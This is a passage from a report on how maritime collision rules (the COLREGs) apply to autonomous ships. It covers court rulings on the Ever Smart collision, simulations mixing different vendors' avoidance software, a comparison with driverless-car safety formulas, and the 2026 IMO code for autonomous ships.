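Briggs and Hamblen treat the boundaries around the crossing rule as precise. This is right for overtaking, which is defined by an angle and a matching change of lights. But the head-on rule applies to courses that are "nearly" opposite, so two ships can disagree about whether it applies. A ship with another slightly to port would turn to starboard if it judged the encounter head-on, and hold its course if it judged it a crossing. The rules reduce this problem by requiring a ship in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on. The other ship would normally turn to starboard under either rule, but it may turn too little if it expects the first ship to turn as well.

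At night a navigator judges another ship's direction partly from the spacing of its masthead lights. Miyoshi and colleagues write that warships with the Aegis combat system have masts unusually close together, so observers sometimes mistake a crossing warship for an oncoming one. They doubt that software would recognise and correct this mistake any better than people do.

A wrong guess about the other ship's plans can have the same effect. Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel in which the pilot of a bulk carrier recognised a ferry on radar and assumed it was on its usual route across his bow. Under the crossing rule, that would have made the bulk carrier the give-way ship, so he began turning to starboard, in the small steps that Rule 8 discourages. The ferry was actually turning to port to head southwest, outside the shipping lanes, and find a clearer place to cross them.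 It kept turning, and the ships collided.

With three ships, the roles can conflict. Suppose a southbound ship approaches the westbound cargo ship from its starboard side. The westbound ship must keep clear of the southbound ship while holding its course for the northbound one. According to Miyoshi and colleagues, the COLREGs have no provision for encounters between three ships, and mariners fall back on ordinary practice. Porathe warns that in heavy traffic, such as that off the northern tip of Denmark, giving way to one ship may create a new conflict with another, starting a chain of conflicts that is hard to predict.

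Courts have found a partial solution by reading the stand-on duty loosely. In a 1928 case, a judge explained that a ship keeps its course if it does what its purpose requires: "you keep your speed although you stop to pick up a pilot". Briggs and Hamblen add that the purpose must be reasonably apparent to the give-way ship, and that it includes obeying other rules, such as the duty to avoid a third vessel. The westbound ship may therefore turn to avoid the southbound ship, and the northbound ship must still keep clear of the westbound ship. This works if the northbound ship has noticed the southbound ship and can guess the reason for the turn. A program that extends every stand-on ship's track in a straight line would fail to predict the turn.

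### The ordinary practice of seamen

Rule 2 covers what the other rules leave out. Obeying the other rules does not excuse a ship or its crew for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires. A ship may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe remarks that if you have had an accident, you have probably broken one or both parts of Rule 2.

Some of what everyone does at sea rests on this practice alone. Miyoshi and colleagues observe, for instance, that no rule requires a moving ship to keep clear of one at anchor. A program containing only the written rules would lack this instruction, which every cadet takes for granted.

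Rule 8 also requires "good seamanship" when a ship acts to avoid collision. Briggs and Hamblen regard compliance with the rules as the first principle of good seamanship and allow a departure only where following them would cause immediate danger. Software still has to recognise when this narrow exception applies, and human navigators disagree on whether software should try. In the Kobe survey, 96 of the 130 respondents wanted autonomous ships to show seamanship, but only 69 would let them ignore the regulations in a critical situation. Most of the other 61 thought that machines can respond only to situations they have met before. Fewer than half of all respondents recognised the emergency exception as part of the COLREGs, although it closely follows Rule 2.

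### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

Shortly before midnight on 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel less than 400 metres wide. The loaded tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting just outside the channel for a pilot, who was still aboard Ever Smart. The night was clear, and the ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes before they collided. The bearing between them barely changed in that time. Ever Smart was on the tanker's starboard side.

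Fourteen minutes before the collision, the tanker's master overheard the port's controllers telling a tug to pass a mile astern of a waiting tanker. He thought they were talking to Ever Smart and concluded that it would turn to port on leaving the channel. This made no sense to him, but he did not ask the controllers about it. From ten minutes before the collision, Ever Smart was on the wrong side of the channel. Its pilot left four minutes later, after warning its master about a vessel to port. After that nobody aboard kept a proper look-out, and the ship sped up.

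The tanker was moving at about two knots. Five minutes before the collision, it reached the point where it would normally have turned to starboard to line up with the channel, but the master still expected Ever Smart to go the other way and carried on across the entrance. He ordered full astern two minutes before the collision, with little effect. In the last 30 seconds, he and the pilot, who was by then in his launch, told Ever Smart to turn hard to starboard. Ever Smart struck the tanker's bow at 12.4 knots. Its automatic radar plotting had been following the pilot launch instead of the tanker, and the tanker's automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's position and course, was out of order. Losses were $9.3 million for the tanker and $2.5 million for Ever Smart.

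Both owners accepted the same electronic reconstruction of the ships' movements but disagreed about which rule applied. If this was a crossing, the tanker Alexandra 1 was the give-way ship and should have kept well clear. But Rule 9 requires a ship following a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side of the channel, and the tanker's owners argued that this rule displaced the crossing rule for a ship preparing to enter. On their argument, the tanker only had to approach in a seamanlike way, and the two ships would have passed port side to port side.

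Nigel Teare, the Admiralty judge who tried the case in 2017, agreed with the tanker's owners. He thought that two sets of rules with different requirements would cause confusion. In any case, he did not think the crossing rule applied, because the tanker had been drifting on headings that varied by 28 degrees and so had no defined course. He put 80% of the liability on Ever Smart, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2018.

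In February 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it on the crossing rule. Briggs and Hamblen, who gave the judgment, held that a steady bearing is enough to make two ships crossing ships, even if one of them is not holding a steady course. A change in another ship's heading can be hard to see at night, whereas anyone with a compass can check its bearing. If the rule also required a steady course, some encounters would carry a real risk of collision but have no rule about which ship should move. They did not accept that good seamanship could fill that gap, because it is safer for the ships to know which must keep clear than for each to guess what the other will do.

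The court held that the crossing rule stops applying at a channel entrance only once an approaching ship is on its final approach and is adjusting its course to reach the starboard side of the entrance. Alexandra 1 was still waiting to enter, so the rule applied and the ship could have stopped or turned away.

Four judges read the rules one way and five read them the other, with the same facts and years to consider them. Two programs written in 2018 could have assigned the roles differently at the mouth of that channel, and the Court of Appeal would have agreed with the one that is wrong under today's law. The distinction the five judges drew still leaves a difficulty for software, because a ship in Ever Smart's position has to judge from outside whether a slow tanker is waiting or has begun its approach.

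### Dividing the blame

The case then went back for a new division of liability. Teare (2022) called the Supreme Court's test novel but applied it, and he had to decide how many minutes before the collision a turn would count as "early and substantial". His nautical advisers thought the tanker's crew should have recognised the steady bearing within five minutes of sighting Ever Smart, which was 18 minutes before the collision. Three minutes would normally be enough, but there were many lights ashore. The advisers would have turned the tanker at once to a heading of at least 180 degrees. Teare decided that the latest acceptable time was 13 minutes before the collision. The tanker's owners proposed a turn towards the channel four or five minutes before, which would have been too late and too small for Ever Smart's crew to notice.

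The stand-on ship, Ever Smart, still bore most of the blame. Teare found that the tanker had done more to cause the collision, because its failure to keep clear let the ships get close, but that Ever Smart had contributed far more to the damage through its speed. Ever Smart should have slowed down substantially about four minutes before the collision. It also had no excuse for keeping no look-out, and if it had stayed on its own side of the channel, the ships would have missed each other by about 140 metres.

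Ever Smart's lawyers argued that the word "may" in Rule 17 could not create a duty to act. Teare replied that by then a stand-on ship had to act anyway, and that Rule 2 would have required the same.

The judge hesitated between assigning Ever Smart 75% and 70% of the liability, and chose 70% to give enough weight to the tanker's breach of the crossing rule. Compared with the first judgment, this moved about $1.2 million of the combined losses from one owner to the other. Ever Smart had the right of way, but its owner still bore more than twice the other owner's share, which matters to any company that programs its ships to insist on their right of way.

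### Should the rules contain numbers?

Porathe argues that the COLREGs should stay general and that the precision belongs in the algorithms. Rules that specified a distance and an angle for every situation would be very long and still incomplete, he argues, and ships and training change over time. Developers could study the recorded tracks of ships in a given area to learn when navigators there usually act, and set the algorithms' thresholds to match. He insists that the resulting behaviour must make sense to people on other ships, who may be puzzled by a program that detects a conflict hours ahead and quietly steers around it.

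This approach deals well with the difference between a port entrance and the open ocean. It works less well when several companies do it separately, because each can arrive at precise thresholds that don't match the others'. Recorded tracks also include customs that contradict the rules. Software trained on the fast ferry's route might learn that a stand-on ship should get out of the way.

Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, found a wide range of expert opinion in earlier work. Some experts want autonomous ships to follow the existing rules. Others consider amendments unavoidable, though some of them would keep the changes small. In a review completed in May 2021, before its 2026 code for autonomous ships, IMO concluded that fully autonomous ships would require amendments to the COLREGs but that as much of the text as possible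 should stay.

Between January and March 2021, Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers to choose between the current text of each rule and an amended version, or rate them equal. Overall, the officers opposed putting numbers into the rules but accepted minor changes to terms and definitions. Officers with more experience were slightly more open to change. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession.

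The result also depends on the numbers they saw. One amendment tied risk of collision to a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of six minutes. Under that distance limit, the two cargo ships, due to pass 0.71 miles apart, would never be at risk, so neither would have to give way. Another defined "early" action in open water as action taken at a distance of two miles. At that distance, the northbound ship could turn 90 degrees and still pass only 0.82 miles from the other. A third defined a readily apparent change of course as at least 15 degrees, the turn that nearly causes a collision in the table above, though it also set a minimum passing distance of half a mile. An officer could sensibly reject all three amendments and still want better figures.

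Miyoshi and colleagues asked more generally whether "ample time" needs a numerical standard, and opinion was more evenly divided, with 57 of the 130 respondents saying yes and 73 saying no. They surveyed 104 employees of two shipping companies, six staff of a training agency and 20 pilots between November 2020 and February 2021. Some answers differed widely by employer and nationality. At the bigcompany, 13% of the Japanese seafarers wanted new rules on restricted visibility, compared with 69% of their foreign colleagues. Across the whole sample, 65% saw no need for such rules, although the paper's discussion reports a majority in favour of revision. Neither survey's sample can establish what seafarers in general want, and respondents in both were mostly judging ships they had not yet encountered.

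The case for numbers is strongest for the period in Rule 17 when both ships may act. Suppose the northbound ship's software treats ten minutes before the closest approach as early enough to act, while the westbound ship's software acts if the northbound ship has not done so by twelve minutes before. At twelve minutes the westbound ship halves its speed, which alone would widen the pass to 1.7 miles. Two minutes later the northbound ship, which has not yet detected the change on radar, halves its own speed as planned. They now pass 0.85 miles apart, closer than either company allows. A rule could prevent this by setting a time before which the stand-on ship must not act and requiring the give-way ship to act sooner. That time would have to vary with the waters and the ships, because a deadline early enough for two cargo ships in mid-ocean could already be over when ships leaving a harbour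 first see each other.

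## What happens when agents run different avoidance software

The COLREGs let a navigator judge when to act and how much room to leave, but a program needs a number for each. A program typically starts to deal with another ship at a *trigger*, usually a set time to closest point of approach (TCPA) or a set distance. It then chooses a manoeuvre that keeps the other ship out of its *safety zone*, the water it tries to keep clear around its own ship, and repeats the calculation as both ships move. Two companies that agree on what the rules mean can still build programs that differ at every step.

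*COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a study published by the Swedish maritime research centre Lighthouse, tested two avoidance programs in simulated traffic. They were Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), made by the Finnish company Wärtsilä, and SHIPMAN, made by SEAMADE.

| | AIM | SHIPMAN |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A TCPA that the operator sets | A distance: 30 ship lengths when crossing or overtaking, 40 when meeting head-on |
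| Room to leave | An off-centre oval zone that the operator sets | A fixed passing distance for each type of encounter |
| Manoeuvre | A new route around the other ships | A standard manoeuvre, such as steering for a point five lengths astern of a crossing ship |
| When standing on | May move if another ship is going to enter its zone | Holds course and speed |

For a container ship, AIM's default zone reaches 0.37 nautical miles ahead, 0.27 to starboard, 0.18 to port and 0.09 astern. The larger zone in the study reaches 1 mile ahead, 0.75 to starboard, 0.5 to port and 0.25 astern.

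A zone of this shape can reverse the ships' roles in an encounter even if both ships use the same one. On their original courses, the two cargo ships pass 0.71 miles apart, and the northbound ship crosses a mile ahead of the westbound one. With the small zones, neither program would act. With the large zones, the northbound ship cuts through the westbound ship's zone, which extends furthest ahead and to starboard, but the westbound ship passes behind the northbound ship and never enters its zone. The westbound ship would therefore manoeuvre, although it is the stand-on ship, and the give-way ship would not.

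### The Lighthouse simulations

Weber and colleagues first tested AIM in simple encounters, setting a give-way ship's trigger at 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes while the other ships held their courses. AIM suggested different kinds of manoeuvre at different trigger times, rather than the sharper turn one would expect from a later trigger, so another ship could not easily predict what the give-way ship would do.

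In one crossing, the give-way ship had the small zone and was due to cross half a mile ahead of the stand-on ship, whose zone reached a mile ahead. The give-way ship's program at first detected no danger, then wavered, then turned the ship to starboard. The new track ran through the stand-on ship's zone, so the stand-on ship turned to starboard too. That cleared the give-way ship's zone, so its program turned it back to port to rejoin its route, and it ended up chasing the ship it was supposed to avoid. In a series of overtaking tests, the overtaken ship never held its course and speed, although the COLREGs require it to.

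AIM also kept no record of how an encounter began. After each manoeuvre, it treated the new route as its plan and reassessed the traffic. In one case, the stand-on ship turned to port, and the give-way ship slowed down to let it pass. The give-way ship then appeared to be a new threat to the stand-on ship's new route, so the stand-on ship turned again, and the give-way ship had to respond again. The two eventually passed at a safe distance, but Weber and colleagues warn that such recalculations could loop without ever reaching a solution.

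The main tests had three ships in each of three coastal settings. Near Anholt, one ship had to give way to a second but had little room to turn to starboard, while a third had to give way to both. Near Fehmarn, one ship was overtaking another, both had to give way to a third, and a prohibited military area limited their room to starboard. Off Halland, one ship was overtaking a second while meeting a third head-on.

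Weber and colleagues first gave all three ships AIM and ran each scenario several times, with triggers of 12 or 18 minutes and small or large zones. They then tried the six possible mixes of AIM and SHIPMAN, but only off Halland and only with AIM's trigger at 12 minutes. They ran each mix with both sizes of AIM's zones.

The settings mattered at least as much as who wrote the code. Some settings produced orderly tracks and others "rather erratic" ones. The orderly examples that Weber and colleagues single out are the mixes of AIM and SHIPMAN with small zones, so mixing two developers' programs did not always cause disorder. Disorder also occurred in some cases where every ship ran the same program.

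In an earlier Lighthouse project, human crews steered ships through the same three scenarios. Their tracks were very orderly, although people differ in experience and in how they read the rules. This may be partly because the crews were flexible and could pick one of AIM's suggestions or change it as the other ships moved.

The study shows that reasonable-looking settings can produce erratic traffic, but it does not measure how often this would happen or how dangerous it would be. The simulated water was calm, with good visibility and no current, and the ships had almost perfect information about one another. Weber and colleagues judged the tracks by eye and reported no collision rates. Wärtsilä was still developing AIM and intended it to advise a crew, not to steer a ship alone. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary bugs may have caused some of the odd behaviour.

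### What each program assumes about the others

Later work studies differences in assumptions rather than settings. When an autonomous ship meets a conventional one, each decides separately how to avoid a collision, using different reasoning, and their manoeuvres can clash. In *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships in mixed navigation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose having the two ships negotiate.

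*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for boats to coordinate without negotiating, using simulations of small autonomous boats on maps of Amsterdam's canals. Ten times a second, each boat's program considers many possible movements for itself and every boat nearby, scores the combinations for progress, collisions and broken rules, and carries out its own part of the resulting plan. Because every boat scores combinations in the same way, their plans tend to be compatible.

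In 260 runs in which the boats sent no messages, every boat reached its destination without a collision. The lack of messages did slow them down in narrow water. On the Herengracht canal, four boats took 56 seconds on average to reach their destinations, compared with about 41 when each knew where the others were heading.

For comparison, Trevisan and colleagues changed one assumption, so that each boat expected the others to keep their course and speed and planned only for itself. With four boats, 13 of 60 runs ended in a collision and another 5 in deadlock. When two boats met head-on, both steered left in a quarter of the runs, although the rules required them to steer right. All the boats still ran identical software, so these failures came from each program's wrong assumption about what the others would do.

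In the successful version, each boat had a correct picture of the others, an advantage that ships with different owners would lack. The boats all had the same scoring and handled the same way, and each knew the others' exact position and speed. Just trying to work out what the other side wants may not help much. When Yang and colleagues told language models in their crossing game to infer the other player's intention before acting, several of the models still had a higher collision risk than people and did not improve significantly over the plain instructions.

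These experiments improve on the Lighthouse study by counting failures over many runs, but they do not mix products from different companies. The six Halland combinations are still more direct evidence about such mixes, though that evidence is limited.

### Turning the rules into logic

Programs can also disagree about which rule applies. Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, try to settle this with a ranked tree of rules, based on the text of the COLREGs, court decisions and seafarers' practice. The program works through the tree from the top:

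- Tier 0 asks whether there is immediate danger. If so, the ship may depart from the other rules.
- Tiers 1 to 3 check for ships with special status, poor visibility, and narrow channels or traffic lanes.
- Tier 4 classifies the encounter as overtaking, head-on or crossing.
- Tier 5 resolves any conflict, normally in favour of the more specific rule or the higher tier.
- Tiers 6 to 8 check that the manoeuvre is safe, send the required signals and record the reasoning.

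The program is built on short logical statements. Under one, the crossing rule applies to ships X and Y if there is a risk of collision and neither the overtaking rule nor the head-on rule applies. Under another, X gives way if the crossing rule applies and Y is to starboard. The program gets the inputs for these statements by dividing the horizon into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees each. Two ships are head-on only if each is in the other's single forward sector, which gives the vague phrase "nearly reciprocal courses" a precise boundary.

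Verma and colleagues work through three cases. In one, an autonomous cargo ship must give way to a tanker on its starboard side, but it has shallow water to starboard and a fishing vessel to port. The duty to the fishing vessel ranks higher, so the ship cannot turn to port. It slows down substantially and turns slightly to starboard. In another, a ship overtaking in a narrow channel slows down and abandons the manoeuvre when it meets a crossing ship.

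In the remaining, more doubtful case, an autonomous cargo ship is in a narrow channel, its deep draught limits where it can go, and a ferry is crossing from starboard. The crossing rule alone would make the cargo ship give way. The tree ranks the ship's special status higher, so the ship holds its course on the assumption that the ferry will pass astern. But the COLREGs only require other vessels to avoid *impeding* a ship constrained by its draught, and under Rule 8 such a ship must still follow the steering rules in full once there is a risk of collision. A second developer could reasonably conclude that the cargo ship must give way. If the ferry ran that developer's program, both ships would hold their courses, which is the worst outcome in the crossing game.

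Verma and colleagues also describe the Ever Smart judgment inconsistently. In their table, the crossing rule correctly applies until a ship's final approach to the channel, but in their discussion they write that the court put the narrow-channel rule first. Such slips are easier to find in a written tree than in a neural network, which is the best argument for the method. Each decision comes with a list of the rules behind it, so a regulator could compare two companies' trees before their ships met. Verma and colleagues assume perfect sensors, leave encounters in poor visibility for later and have not yet tested the tree in simulation.

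Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, propose that regulators rank one rule above another only where the law clearly does. Suppose a ship must hold its course because another is overtaking it, but must also turn to give way to a third. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above both duties but do not rank the two against each other. Each manufacturer may choose an order for them and add its own aims, such as a short route, below the legal ones. Lercher and colleagues prove that these additions can rule out some of the stable combinations of manoeuvres the law allows but cannot create new ones, so a manufacturer can customise its ships without making an illegal combination acceptable.

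This alone does not determine which of the remaining combinations the ships choose. In the main version, ships exchange lists of the combinations they can accept and pick one using a common score and tie-break rule. In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, the chosen combination broke a rule only when the breach was unavoidable or when another duty of higher or unranked priority forced it. The tests were simpler than real traffic because each ship committed to a complete track before the encounter began.

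### Two cars with different braking assumptions

Driverless cars offer a cleaner example, because their makers have put a basic traffic rule into a formula. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known part gives the minimum gap a car must leave behind the car in front:

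d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

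Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs up to 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 = 111.35 metres to stop, and the front car needs at least 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 55.1 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no crash will occur if every car complies. Once the gap shrinks to the minimum safe distance, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes. The formula already allows for the worst case, so the car stops in time. In a line of traffic, each car has to respond only to the one ahead, so its duties don't conflict the way a ship's can when it is between two others. RSS has similar rules for sideways distances and junctions. The guarantee holds only if the sensors are accurate, the brakes and road surface allow braking at b, and no car ahead brakes harder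 than B.

Now suppose the two cars come from different makers. The rear car's maker assumes that other cars brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, so its formula gives a gap of only 36.4 metres. But the front car can brake at 8. If the front car makes an emergency stop and the rear car responds in the slowest way its rule permits, the rear car is 18.75 metres short of the room it needs. It hits the stationary front car at about 49 km/h, even though both cars have followed RSS as their makers programmed it.

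The maker with the lower value for B also benefits in ordinary traffic, because its cars follow more closely and fewer drivers cut in ahead of them. If each maker picks its own value, competition pushes B down.

IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, deals with part of this problem. For common driving situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, but it does not set their values. One maker could assume braking of 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², and both could comply if each could defend its figure as reasonable. A regulator can at least use the list to decide which figures to ask for.

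In the summer of 2024, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly honked at one another as they manoeuvred in a San Francisco car park, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed them to honk at vehicles that reversed too close, which makes sense when the other driver is a careless human. Between two Waymos, the honking served no purpose and woke the neighbours, and the company fixed it with a software update. If the cars had belonged to two companies, each could have changed only its own cars' software.

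### One algorithm, common numbers or a common test

The most direct remedy would be to require the same algorithm in every ship. Weber and colleagues lean this way, calling for a common set of rules and algorithms that reflects how professional mariners behave. Trevisan and colleagues' results support the idea, provided the algorithm allows for the other ships' reactions. But ships running the same algorithm could still give it different inputs. In a current, a program that uses movement over the ground instead of the ships' headings can mistake a head-on encounter for a crossing. A common algorithm also would not cover the crewed ships that will share the sea with autonomous ones for decades.

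If every agent ran the same software, any fault in it would spread to the whole fleet. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged the movement of a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and hit it. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. A car running different software might not have made the same mistake.

Common numbers would leave companies free to write their own code. This works well for a quantity like B, where one published figure would have prevented the crash between the two cars. Figures are harder to choose at sea. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of ship tracks in Norwegian waters, in which ships on average acted 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 0.6 miles apart, but both figures varied widely. The performance standard for ships' radar plotting also allows an error of 0.3 miles in the closest point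 of approach (CPA), almost as much as AIM's default zone extends ahead, so two ships with the same threshold could disagree about whether they had crossed it. And as the large zones showed, a common number can still produce the wrong roles if the program ignores who should give way when applying it.

A common performance test would let companies choose their own code and numbers, and would check only how the ships behave. The test would need other ships that react, and present methods are weak at simulating them. Ishii and Tamaru point out in *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation of Maritime Autonomous Surface* that in most simulations the other ships hold their course and speed or follow a fixed track. They built more realistic ships from a week of tracks off eastern Japan. Of some 822,000 data points from head-on or nearly head-on encounters,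 36% came from ships that ended up passing starboard to starboard. Ships pass port to port when both turn to starboard, as the head-on rule requires. A program trained only against ships that follow the rules would be poorly prepared for that traffic.

Recent studies provide material for harder tests. Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025) rebuilt scenarios from real collisions. No standard existed for simulating interactive traffic, so *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) introduces simulated ships that follow the traffic rules and respond to other ships, and tests them in 4,049 critical scenarios.

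A fixed list of scenarios would still favour whichever product it was designed around. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a stress test that automatically searches for traffic that will make an avoidance system fail. The simplified system it tests has a known weakness in that it ranks ships that threaten it at the same time and deals with them in turn instead of together. A program like that could pass every two-ship test on a list and still fail in heavier traffic.

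The number of combinations is another obstacle. Two products can be mixed among three ships in six ways, as in the Halland runs, but ten products can be mixed in 990 ways. Each mix would need testing in every scenario and at every setting, and each software update would require new tests. A regulator could reduce the testing by first standardizing a few numbers, starting with those that determine when a stand-on ship may maneuver, and then testing products against each other in the encounters where they still differ most.

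Companies would not have to reveal their code for this. Weber and colleagues linked the two developers' simulators through a standard data protocol, so AIM and SHIPMAN ships could share the same water while Wärtsilä kept its algorithm secret. A regulator would also need a pass mark, such as a minimum passing distance or a limit on how often a stand-on ship may turn, because examiners may disagree about which tracks are orderly.

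## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

IMO is the obvious body to set common numbers or a common test at sea. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which is annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code settles several questions that arise when autonomous ships meet other traffic, but it includes neither common numbers nor a common test.

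In resolution MSC.595(111), the committee invited governments to put the Code into effect from 1 July 2026. The Code is not mandatory and uses "should" where a binding text would use "shall". IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the voluntary period as a chance for states to try the Code before it becomes binding.

### Which ships it covers

The Code covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Under the resolution, governments are asked to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships, so it would not have applied to the US Navy's drone boats off California.

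The Code defines a MASS as a ship that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", which can include a ship with a full crew. The technology must replace or add to work that the crew would otherwise do in running the ship, so ordinary automation is not enough. The flag state must also find that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for the ship. Both cargo ships in the running example would probably qualify.

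### Approval, one ship at a time

A company that wants a certificate agrees on the evaluation criteria with its flag state, assesses the risks, and tests the ship and its software. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The company must also define an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, including the weather, the area and the traffic. The Code's example of a traffic limit is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", with X left for the company to fill in.

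One of the Code's objectives is for all ships to coexist safely without impeding each other, but ships are approved separately. The plan for testing a ship should cover unexpected inputs, faults and failures, but the Code does not call for a test against another company's avoidance program. A software update may require a new survey of the updated ship, but not of the ships it will meet. If the two cargo ships fly different flags, two governments could each approve a sound program without either checking how the programs behave together.

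### No special right of way

Companies must plan an autonomous ship's operations on the understanding that it "does not have any privilege over conventional ships". This requirement conflicts with the American proposal to class uncrewed ships as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, but is consistent with the views of most respondents in the Kobe survey.

The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege, but it also calls for them to comply with the COLREGs, including the duties of a stand-on ship. A company that programmed its ships to give way to everyone, as the fast ferry from Gothenburg did, would therefore depart from both the Code and the COLREGs.

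### A human master for every ship

Under the Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. The Code does not limit the number of ships per master or operator. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the centre's approval.

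The people in charge should always be ready to take over from the software, and they should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they do. That phrase is as open to interpretation here as it is in the COLREGs. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

How this would work in an encounter depends on each ship's approval. Suppose the northbound ship turns 40 degrees to starboard to pass a mile astern of the westbound ship, as in the earlier table. At the closest approach, it will be 1.7 miles east of its planned track. Under the Code, the navigation system should alert the master when the ship must depart from the voyage plan, and the master should approve any change to the plan itself. The Code does not specify whether an avoiding turn counts as such a change, or whether the program may begin the turn before the master replies.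 One company's ship could turn at once while another's waits for a person, and there would be no way to tell from a nearby ship which to expect.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between autonomy and required human oversight, and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under the Code. She used the draft because the final text was not yet public. The adopted definition seems to avoid a strict contradiction. A system is autonomous if it can decide on actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", which leaves room for a person to watch and step in. Oversight is still difficult in practice, because an operator who rarely has to act must be able to take over in the middle of an encounter.

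### What happens in a fallback state

A ship that leaves its operational envelope should enter a *fallback state*, which the company has defined in advance and can test. Losing the link to shore may trigger this. The Code does not prescribe what the ship should do in a fallback state, and the company may define several for different failures. Each should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment.

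A ship that stops can spoil another ship's manoeuvre. Suppose the northbound ship makes its 40-degree turn ten minutes into the example, and eight minutes later the westbound ship loses its link and stops. If the westbound ship could stop instantly, the northbound ship would then be on course to pass about 170 metres from it instead of a mile. The northbound ship would still have 11 minutes to turn again, provided it detected the change quickly.

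A careful risk assessment might rule out such a stop in traffic. But the Code only calls for the ship to be able to notify its own crew and remote operators that it is entering a fallback state. It adds no duty to tell nearby ships. They would have to rely on the signals the COLREGs already require, such as the lights of a vessel not under command, if the stopped ship qualified as one.

Traffic limits could cause a similar problem for a whole group. If several autonomous ships in a busy strait have the same value for X, the arrival of a few more ships could push all of them out of their envelopes at about the same time. Under the Code, companies should plan for events that affect several systems at once, but this applies only to systems on the same ship.

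### The three tests for collision avoidance

The chapter on navigation takes the COLREGs as they stand. Where software or a remote operator handles collision avoidance, the Code adds three "expected performances":

- Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits.
- Any avoiding action should follow from an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to avoid it.
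- The action should not lead to another situation that poses an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

None of these gives a distance, an angle or a number of minutes. The definition of intolerable risk, "neither be negligible nor tolerable", does not help a programmer much. The two companies whose programs acted ten and twelve minutes before the closest approach could both argue that their timing was reasonable.

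The last of the three addresses the chain of conflicts that Porathe feared in heavy traffic. But a program can apply it only by predicting how the other ships will respond, and the Code does not standardise those predictions.

### Connections to shore, but no protocol between ships

The Code's provision on interoperability is a single sentence: "Compatibility and interoperability with systems, devices, applications, and technologies should be ensured." It does not mention other ships. Elsewhere in the Code, "compatibility" and "interoperability" refer to how well a ship's equipment works with its remote control station.

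The code's chapter on connectivity aims to maintain the link between a ship and its own operations centre. That link should survive a single failure, protect the data and give priority to the most important messages. There is no message format for announcing a turn to another ship, and no rule about what a reply would commit either ship to.

Autonomous ships still have to meet the radio requirements of SOLAS, and a remote operator should be able to communicate through the ship. IMO is also working on data exchange outside the Code. The same committee session added the radio system VDES to IMO's rules, and Lloyd's Register's *NCSR 13 summary report* lists guidance on route exchange for approval in December 2026.

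### Records of automated decisions

After a collision, investigators need to know what each program detected and why it acted. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to fully reconstruct the ship's operations, including its automated decisions. Companies should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request. All autonomous ships should also carry a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder.

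The logs could make miscoordination easier to diagnose than it was for Ever Smart and Alexandra 1, where the courts had to work out what each crew had been thinking. But one ship's log can show only one side of an encounter. The Code specifies "an appropriate format" without defining a common one, so investigators may have to match two different sets of records held by companies under different flags. The logs may also serve as evidence in disputes over who pays.

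### Why the Code sets goals instead of numbers

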